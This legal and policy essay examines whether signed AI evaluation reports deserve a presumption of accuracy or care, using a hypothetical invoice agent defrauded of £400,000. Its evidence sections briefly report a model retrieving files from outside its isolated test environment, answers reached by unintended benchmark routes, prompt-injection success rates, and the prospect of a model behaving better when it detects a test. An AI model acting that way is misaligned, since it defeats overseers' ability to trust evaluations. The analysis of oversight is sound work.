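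Some results are also narrow and easy to check. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside each environment verified whether the attack had worked, so the result did not depend on an AI model's judgment. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into small differences. Attackers succeeded twice in 2,800 computer-use attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, a difference that Anthropic said could be noise.

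Saved records let people correct mistakes later. After publishing its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a better detection method and found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes on a web-research test. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version that used several agents, Anthropic flagged 11 answers, removed the leaked material and ran those questions again. Eight answers were still correct. The errors in the original scores were too small to matter for most purposes.

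Comparisons can still be useful when some problems with a test make its absolute failure rates unreliable. If the developer gives two versions of its agent the same tasks and one makes ten times as many bad payments, the difference is informative even if nobody knows how often either would fail for a real customer. But the Shade results show that a ranking can depend on the attack, so the developer should compare the versions in more than one way.

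A failure in a test is often stronger evidence than a pass. If an agent pays a fraudster even once in a realistic test, that proves it can make such a payment, whereas a thousand tasks without one cannot prove that it can't. A report that includes failures also gives the reader some reason to think that the tests were hard enough to reveal them.

### Logged events, measurements and judgments

An evaluation report usually contains logged events, measurements and judgments. A logged event is something a record shows happening, such as a payment leaving an account. A measurement is a number that depends partly on how the testers chose, graded and counted the cases. A judgment is a conclusion someone draws from the events and measurements.

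The examples below come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Statement | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 retrieved files from outside its isolated test environment | Logged event | Whether the record of the trial is complete and accurate |
| Attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts on a fixed benchmark | Measurement | The choice of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the model's settings |
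| Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in about 4,100 simulated investigations | Measurement | The choice of scenarios and the scores given by an AI judge |
| The test of running covert influence campaigns is inconclusive | Judgment | How much a high score means when the targets are simulated |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Judgment | How Anthropic weighs all its evidence |

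The influence-campaign test shows that a developer's conclusion can differ from what the scores alone suggest. A version of the model with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic declined to conclude that the model had reached that tier, because the scores were close to the test's maximum and Claude simulated the people being influenced. Another company could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same scores.

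Mowshowitz argues that such risk assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes" because the company gathers plenty of data and then decides whether the new model crosses a threshold. This slightly understates the role of the data, which can rule out some conclusions. But Mowshowitz accepts several of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 and rejects its conclusion on automated AI research, as one would expect if these conclusions are matters of judgment.

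Logged events come closest to what an officer records in a constat. A measurement is only partly like such a record, because an officer could confirm the count but not the choice of tasks or the grader's marks. A judgment is like a medical diagnosis, which Italian judges may freely assess.

The same sentence in an evaluation report can state a logged event, a measurement or a judgment, depending on how the developer produced it. "No payments to unverified accounts in 1,000 simulated tasks" is close to a logged event if a script checked the account numbers, and a measurement if an AI grader marked the transcripts. If "unverified" means that a careful employee would have been suspicious, the result depends on 1,000 small judgments, but the developer's signature looks the same in all three cases.

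## Whether developers or auditors meet the conditions for trusting official records

The developer in the invoice case holds no public office, but its lawyers could still argue that its report deserves the trust that courts give to official records. Their argument would run as follows:

1. Courts trust an official record because the official has a legal duty to make it, has no stake in what it shows, follows a settled routine, is personally liable for falsehood, and leaves the record in public custody.
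2. A signed evaluation report can meet enough of these conditions.
3. A record that meets enough of them deserves a similar presumption, whoever made it.

### Why courts trust official records

John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped American evidence law for much of the twentieth century, gave two grounds for admitting official statements without having the officials testify. One was necessity, since officials would get little else done if every litigant could summon them to court. The other was that an official with a duty to record something will probably record it correctly. Wigmore thought publicity also helped, because public inspection exposes errors. McCormick's treatise on evidence gives much the same reasons.

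English judges also considered whether a record was made for public use. In *Sturla v Freccia* (1880), the House of Lords refused to admit a Genoese government committee's report as proof of a man's age, partly because the committee had written it for officials rather than for the public to consult.

The conditions of disinterest, routine and personal liability come from the American rules on investigative reports and business records, and from Bandel's argument for German notaries.

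An opponent could object to the first premise by arguing that courts don't check these conditions. A small American town gets the benefit of its seal however badly it keeps its files, and Judge Brown based the presumption in *Latif* on respect for another branch of government. On this view, the presumption depends on public office, so a private company can't earn it by acting like a public office. The best reply is that public office alone doesn't explain the limits courts place on the presumption. Italian courts protect an official's direct observations more strongly than the same official's impressions, and Judge Tatel considered the process that produced the report on Latif. The conditions are therefore a reasonable guide to extending the presumption, even if courts don't apply them to a town clerk.

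The third premise, that developers or auditors meet these conditions, is weaker. Wigmore's necessity argument, that testifying would keep officials from their work, hardly applies to a developer, whose engineers would have to testify only in its own lawsuits. The conditions also depend on each other. A routine is little reason to trust a record if the person following it profits from one result, and a duty to tell the truth offers less assurance if nobody can see the underlying record. The developer can reply that courts already accept records from interested companies, such as payrolls, and that its engineers may have left by the time of the trial. But the business records exception only lets the jury see a payroll, so this reply supports admitting the report more than presuming it true.

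The second premise depends on who made the report and what the law required of them.

### Duties and penalties in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a new model. They may include the summary in a system card.

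A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The £400,000 payment falls far below that. A large developer's system card could therefore contain a chapter on biological weapons that the law requires and a chapter on unauthorised payments that is voluntary. The developer would then have a legal duty to produce only part of the report.

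SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to mislead the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements, but only large developers can be fined, and the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

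New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act does not count companies as frontier developers if they only build applications on other companies' models. Many makers of invoice agents probably do only that, so the act's duties and fines would not apply to them.

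Illinois has gone further with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had sought such audits in California and New York too, but those provisions did not become law. It also reports that none of the three states' laws lets a private person sue for a violation. The firm could still sue for negligence or fraud, and the Illinois Act expressly preserves duties under other laws.

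The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with six companies. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

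| Source of the duty | What companies produce | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Risk framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones |
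| Illinois, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for large developers; none for auditors |
| White House accord, voluntary | An external audit with no completion date | None |

The incident reports would be of little help in the invoice case. Reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the developer would not have to report the fraudulent payment. California and Illinois also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the reports would resemble the Genoese committee's report more than an open register.

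### The developer's own report

Developers meet the condition of routine best. They test every model before release, and their staff rely on the results. But they change their models, graders and attack methods within months, whereas a birth registrar fills in the same form for decades.

The developer does poorly on the other conditions. It earns money by releasing the agent and would lose money if it lost the lawsuit. The state fines fall on the company, not on the head of safety who signs the report, whereas a French notary who forges a deed risks 15 years in prison. The developer also holds the logs. SB 53 requires it to retain for five years anything it redacts from a published document, but not the transcripts of 1,000 payment tests that it never put in the document.

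A legislature could try to fix this by giving some of the developer's employees a public duty. Under a similar arrangement in American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing choose employees who approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, and the manufacturer's staff usually know the aircraft best.

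Boeing and the FAA certified the 737 MAX under this system. The plane had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none told the agency.

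The committee also found that MCAS became much more powerful during development and that key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. It blamed both the FAA for weak oversight and Boeing for concealment. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority perceived potential undue pressure.

These employees had a public duty, a settled procedure and expertise, but they weren't independent of Boeing, which paid them. Personal liability didn't make up for that. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and the victims' families. Prosecutors charged only one employee, and a jury acquitted him.

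Many safe aircraft have gone through the same system, so one bad certification doesn't prove that delegation always fails. But in December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more say over which employees hold these positions and prohibited managers from interfering with them. An AI developer that wanted official status for its own safety staff would have to accept at least these restrictions.

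### An auditor the developer pays

An outside auditor should have less reason to please the developer. The Illinois Act tries to ensure this by barring either company from having a financial interest in the other and barring the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise, see the unredacted documents, describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. This signed report is the closest thing in current American AI law to the signed official record that the developer would like.

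The auditor certifies that the developer complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. A developer could comply fully with a framework on biological weapons and still sell an agent that pays every invoice it receives, valid or not. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

The Act's ban on false statements and its fines apply to developers, so an auditor who certified a false result would break no rule in the Act that carries a fine, though contract or fraud law might still apply. The Act's rules on custody are also weak. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents, and may insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but years later the auditor might remember the evidence without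 having a copy of it.

The accord has no comparable rules on independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so stricter qualifications could help her business, but the gap she describes is real. She also mentions a new service that combines conventional audits of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The invoice firm would learn more from that than from an Illinois compliance audit, provided the tests included payment fraud.

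The fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows how much a paid certifier can miss. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to certify its quality system under EU rules. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial gel. It didn't test the implants or inspect PIP's business records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

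German and French courts disagreed about TÜV's responsibility. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued for €40,000. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might not comply. The German Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim. In France, the Cour de cassation overturned a ruling in 2018 that had cleared the company, noting that PIP's purchases of the approved gel did not match its production. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

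The European ruling matters most for the proposed presumption. TÜV could have done everything the rules generally required without discovering what was inside the implants. A court that presumed the certificate correct would have presumed only that PIP had a satisfactory quality system on paper, while a patient would naturally have thought the certificate covered her implant. An AI developer could offer an Illinois audit report in the same way, and the firm might think the auditor's signature covered invoice payments. Laws that make certification a defence would add to the temptation to choose an undemanding certifier.

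PIP was able to deceive TÜV partly because it knew the date of each visit, though TÜV's supporters can fairly say that any inspector can be deceived. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, including checks on samples.

Changing how auditors are paid might also help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted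 less. Pollution is easier to measure than an AI agent's judgment, so repeating an AI audit might not expose errors as reliably. Still, the experiment is good evidence that who selects and pays the auditor can matter more than the auditor's promise to be independent.

### A government institute

The US government already tests some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) adds that officials had renegotiated partnerships made under President Biden.

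A government institute like CAISI comes closest to meeting the traditional conditions. Its staff don't earn more if the invoice agent sells well, and federal law requires agencies to preserve their records. A developer that knowingly gave CAISI false test results could also be committing a federal crime, while a false figure in a voluntary system card may carry no specific penalty.

The government is not entirely disinterested, though. Axios describes the administration as focused on accelerating AI innovation, and a bad result for a leading American company could embarrass its officials. The institute also tests by agreement, unlike a registrar of births, who doesn't need the parents' consent to the form, so a developer that disliked the institute's methods might be able to refuse or limit access.

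Publicity is another difficulty. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, links to a report that the White House would not publish the model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, because developers could train on them, but the government could still publish how it chooses tests, marks them and handles failures. If it didn't, the invoice firm could raise Tatel's objection to secret methods.

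An institute that ran the 1,000 payment tests itself, using a published method, would have a decent claim to a presumption that it accurately reported what happened in them.

### What an AI notary would need

The missing official might be an AI notary, a person or body with legal authority to witness and certify tests of AI systems. A French *commissaire de justice* can already watch a test at the developer's invitation. An AI notary would need the power to arrive uninvited, see the settings of the system on sale, and ask how many earlier runs the developer had made. People at Boeing knew about an important test result that the company's regulator lacked, so the notary would also need the right to question engineers without their managers present.

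Random selection would make it harder to prepare for the visit. In the invoice case, banks and fraud specialists could contribute 20,000 tasks to a pool that the developer never sees, and the notary would draw 1,000 of them at random on the day. The notary could then re-mark a random 100 of the transcripts by hand. If the automated grader had wrongly passed 20 bad payments, this check would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If it had wrongly passed only one, the chance would be 10%. If the check finds no errors, the notary should therefore certify only that result, because the grader may still have made some.

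The regulator should choose the notary and pay the fee from a fund to which all developers contribute. Otherwise developers would soon learn which notaries were easiest to satisfy.

The notary would then keep the transcripts, the grader's instructions and the settings, or deposit them somewhere the developer could not alter them. Developers would object that these files contain trade secrets and that a central store would attract hackers. The notary could encrypt the files and release them only on a judge's order, which is a better answer than the Illinois rule that lets the developer forbid copies. The notary could identify the model by a hash instead of storing its weights, as long as the developer had to preserve the model for a later test.

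Notaries should be liable only for what they certify at first hand, such as the identity of the system, the random draw, the number of runs and the payments in the simulated bank's ledger. If they had to pay for every fraud that an agent later fell for, insurers would refuse to cover them or charge more than most developers could afford. A notary who lied about a certified fact should lose the office and face prosecution, and a careless one should owe damages to people who relied on the certificate. A notary who recorded the facts correctly would owe the invoice firm nothing for the £400,000.

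## What effect a report should have on negligence and product defect

Even if an AI notary had certified all 1,000 tests, the firm could still win its lawsuit. It is suing over a single payment, and the court has to decide whether the developer was careless or sold a defective product. The report is evidence on both points. Some legislators want such documents to count for more and have written presumptions of care or safety into statutes. The EU has instead written presumptions that help the injured person.

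### Genuine, correct and careful

Under the weak form of the proposal, a court presumes that the report is genuine. Under the strong form, it also presumes that the findings are correct. A third presumption, that the developer took reasonable care (or, in a product case, that the product was not defective), is easy to confuse with these because the developer would use the same signed report to argue for all three. But even if the findings are correct, whether the developer took reasonable care also depends on what else it could have done, and at what cost.

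American judges often follow a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a confirmation step would stop every bad payment and cost 50p a task, or £1 million a year over 2 million tasks, and that the average bad payment is £5,000. If a report shows no failures in 1,000 test tasks, the true failure rate could reasonably be as high as 0.3%, but it could also be 0.003%. At 0.3%, the agent would make 6,000 bad payments a year and lose £30 million, so the developer should plainly have added the step. At 0.003%, the losses would be £300,000 and the step would cost more than it saved.

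### What the firm must prove

To prove negligence, the firm must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

The duty of care may be the hardest part of the negligence claim to prove. The £400,000 is pure economic loss, meaning the firm lost money without any injury or property damage. English courts usually reject negligence claims for such losses unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's reference for one of its clients. The House of Lords held that a person who gives careless information can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it, but the bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". If the developer sent its report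 to the firm to win the sale, the firm could use the report to establish a duty. The developer might have printed a similar disclaimer on the cover, though English courts can now refuse to enforce an unreasonable one.

The firm would probably sue for breach of contract as well. If the contract promised that the agent would never pay an unverified account, careful testing would be no defence.

The report matters most to whether the developer took reasonable care. It is evidence that the developer considered payment fraud, and of what its managers knew before release. Showing that competitors run similar tests would also help the developer, but following common practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried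 radios at the time.

To prove causation, the firm has to show that a careful developer would have found the weakness and fixed it. The list of tasks could help the firm more than the results. If none of the 1,000 invoices came from a supplier who had just changed bank details, the firm can argue that an obvious test would have exposed the problem.

Product liability is usually strict, so a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A report's account of the developer's diligence therefore matters much less than it does in negligence, and its measurements of the product matter more. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must also show that a safer design was available, and the developer's own report may describe one. For example, OpenAI's card for Astra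 gives a lower rate of unauthorized transactions with a confirmation policy than without. American courts generally exclude purely financial losses from product liability, so a firm that lost only money would usually have to rely on its contract.

### The Texas presumption of no liability

Texas has the kind of presumption an AI developer might want. Under section 82.008 of its civil code, reproduced in Casemine's *Tex. Civ. Prac. & Rem. Code § 82.008*, a court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the manufacturer shows that the product's design, formula or labelling complied with mandatory federal safety standards. Those standards must have governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm.

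The claimant can rebut this presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. A similar presumption applies to products that the government licensed or approved before sale. It also fails if the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented important information, whether before or after approval, according to FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code*. Neither presumption covers manufacturing flaws, such as a badly welded joint in one car.

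Rebutting the presumption can be very difficult in practice. Sarah Milburn was riding in the third row of a Honda minivan and had fastened only part of a seat belt with a detachable anchor. A crash left her paralysed. According to the opinion published by Texas Courts, she argued that the proper way to use the belt was "dangerously unclear", and Honda relied on its compliance with federal standards. A jury found for Milburn, but in 2024 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled for Honda because she had not proved that the standards were inadequate. A dissenting opinion objected that the majority had added requirements nobody could meet and had made a rebuttable presumption conclusive in effect.

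The invoice developer couldn't use section 82.008, because there is no mandatory federal safety standard for AI agents that pay invoices. It would be asking for the same benefit based on tests it had designed itself. The firm would have a harder task than Milburn, who could challenge a public standard, because it would have to argue about the adequacy of a private one while the developer held most of the evidence.

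### Presumptions in AI laws

Under the presumption of conformity in article 40 of the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard, as far as the standard covers those requirements. The presumption can also apply to general-purpose models. European standards bodies write the standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's official journal. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed some of the Act, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026).

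This presumption would help the invoice developer little. Paying invoices is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, whose list of such uses includes credit scoring and recruitment. A test report might help to prove that a company followed a standard, but signing the report doesn't trigger the presumption. A system can also conform to the Act even if its developer was careless about payment fraud.

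American legislators have tried several other arrangements:

| Law or bill | What the company must do | What it gets | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Comply with the act's duties | A presumption of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) | Discover its violation through its own testing, for example, or through internal review while following a recognised risk framework | A defence when the state sues | In force since January 2026 |
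| California SB 813, early version | Obtain certification from a private body approved by the state | A defence to claims for injury or property damage | Introduced in 2025 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model card and design specification | Conditional immunity when a licensed professional uses the AI to serve clients | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 |

Colorado's repeal of its 2024 AI act removed the clearest American example of a presumption of care for AI companies. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.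 Only the state's attorney general could enforce the 2024 act, as is true of its replacement (Ropes & Gray, 2026), so the old presumption would not have applied in an ordinary negligence claim. TRAIGA's defence doesn't apply in one either.

The RISE Act comes closest to addressing signed evaluation reports, because a model card usually contains test results. A company would earn immunity by publishing the card, even if the results were bad. The bill might apply to an accountant who used the agent for a client, but probably not to a clerk who used it to pay the firm's own invoices.

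### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", and the old directive covered products placed on the market before that date, so neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected this in May.

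The invoice firm can't use the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive therefore doesn't cover money lost by AI agents. It also reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses.

Suppose instead that a self-employed electrician uses the same agent at home. The agent opens a fake invoice and runs the attachment, which wipes her customer accounts and her family photographs. She can claim for the photographs but not for the accounts, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent was defective, the fraudster's part in the damage doesn't reduce the developer's liability to her.

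Under articles 9 and 10, her case would run roughly as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the agent's activity history and the attachment.
2. At her request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in a form she can understand.
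3. She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It presumes the same if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
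5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, for example because of its technical complexity, she need only show that a defect or the causal link, whichever she can't prove, is likely. The court then presumes it.
6. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The easier standard in step 5 matters in a country like Germany, where a judge normally needs practical certainty. The directive's explanatory recitals, which Lexaris reprints, use AI as an example. A claimant has to argue that she faces excessive difficulties, but doesn't have to prove them or explain how the AI system works.

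The developer's report would still be useful in steps 2 and 6. It could help to rebut a presumed defect, especially if the tests included malicious attachments. The developer couldn't safely offer the report while withholding the logs, though, because that could lead the court to presume a defect. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that routinely deletes its transcripts might avoid the presumption. The recitals partly close this gap by treating a product's lack of legally required logging as a breach of safety rules.

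Breaking a relevant safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective, but following every rule doesn't create a presumption that it isn't. The AI Act's presumption of conformity might therefore help the developer answer one of the electrician's arguments, but not prove that the agent was safe. Cautious wording also helps little because, according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

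The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the developer knew. A thousand clean tests show only that this developer didn't find the defect. If a security researcher had already published a method that would have exposed the defect, the defence should fail. Member states can remove the defence for some products.

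EU countries have little room to give signed reports a stronger effect in these cases. Article 3 forbids national rules that give claimants more or less protection than the directive does, unless the directive allows them. A French statute presuming that a tested AI product was not defective would probably breach it. A presumption that the report is genuine should cause no difficulty, because qualified seals already carry that presumption.

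### National laws and the missing rules on fault

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. By about September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) listed seven countries that had not yet published a draft, including France and Ireland. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October, but that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. A directive binds states rather than private companies, so an Austrian claimant couldn't invoke article 10 directly against a developer. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

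National versions of the directive may also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences between the drafts on disclosure and on the defence for undiscoverable defects, and warned that claimants might shop around for a favourable court.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir discusses the resulting gaps with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Lawmakers are split over reviving such rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). For now, a business with a purely financial loss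 depends on national law and its contract.

### What a presumption would reward

The best argument for a presumption of care is that developers currently take a risk when they publish a report, because claimants can use it against them. No American state law requires the invoice developer to test for ordinary payment fraud, but a legal benefit might persuade it to.

Liability rules can change professional practice. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) studied American states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national standards. The gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30–50%. But when Maine let doctors in several specialties defend malpractice claims in the 1990s by showing that they had followed official guidelines, hardly any used the defense.

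A presumption that depended on clean results would reward developers for choosing easy tests. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one in 2,000 routine invoices and one in 100 skilful frauds. A developer that tests it on 1,000 routine invoices has about a 61% chance of a clean report. If the developer uses 1,000 skilful frauds instead, the chance is about one in 23,000.

Car makers have responded to tests in this way. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test for the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating there too. The original test had still made drivers safer, which is a fair reason to reward even a narrow test.

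Volkswagen's diesel cars are a more serious example. Their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas an AI model that detects a test might behave better during it without anyone at the developer intending it to.

If courts presumed a report's findings correct, developers would be tempted to word those findings narrowly. "The grader identified no payments to unverified accounts" is true even if the grader missed 50 of them, so the firm could hardly disprove it. A judge would have to read that sentence literally, and not as a finding that no such payments occurred.

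Any benefit should depend on how the developer tested rather than on how well the agent did. If the developer logged its plan in advance, reported every run and deposited the transcripts with a third party, a report of 12 failures in 1,000 difficult fraud tests would earn the same presumption of accurate reporting as a report of none. The developer could also save the cost of calling its engineers as witnesses. It would still fear that claimants would quote the 12 failures. To address this, a legislature could make failures in voluntary tests inadmissible, but that would most protect developers that saw the failures and released the agent anyway.

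## Choosing a rebuttal standard

A legislature that wanted courts to presume anything from the developer's report would also have to decide what the firm must do to defeat that presumption. Existing standards range from raising a doubt to winning a forgery action, so two presumptions with the same wording can differ greatly in strength.

### Five standards, from easiest to hardest

| What the firm must do | Existing example |
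|---|---|
| Raise a real doubt | A German private document with a qualified electronic signature |
| Produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favour on the point | Most presumptions in American federal civil cases |
| Prove the point on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) | A Scottish self-proving document |
| Prove the point by clear evidence | The American presumption of regularity |
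| Win a special forgery action | A French or Italian authentic instrument |

Suppose a former engineer testifies that two of the 1,000 simulated payments went to unverified accounts. If the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that she is right, she has raised a real doubt but has not proved her point on the balance of probabilities. A 60% chance would meet that standard, but probably not a standard of clear evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats standards of proof as probability thresholds of this kind. A forgery action comes last in the list mainly because of its procedure and the risk of a fine.

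The order is only approximate among the easiest standards to meet. When a judge asks whether a reasonable jury could accept the engineer's evidence, the judge normally leaves her credibility to the jury. An engineer whom the judge privately considers a liar can therefore meet that standard without raising a real doubt in the judge's mind. A gap in the log's numbering might raise a real doubt about the test without meeting the jury standard, because a jury could not conclude from the gap alone that a payment went to the wrong account.

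### Thayer and Morgan

American scholars have long disagreed about what happens to a presumption after the opponent brings evidence against it. Under a theory named after James Bradley Thayer, who wrote in the 1890s, the presumption vanishes. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. A generation later, Edmund Morgan argued that a presumption should move the burden of persuasion to the opponent and keep it there.

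Broun (1984), in *The Unfulfillable Promise of One Rule for All Presumptions*, explains the difference with a registered deed. North Carolina courts presume that the owner signed and delivered a registered deed. Suppose a witness testifies that the owner never handed it over. On Thayer's theory, the presumption is then gone, although the jury may still think that people rarely register deeds they have not delivered. On Morgan's theory, the party disputing delivery has to persuade the jury that there was none, and loses if the jury can't decide. Broun adds that Thayer himself was less rigid than the doctrine named after him, and accepted that different presumptions might need different rules.

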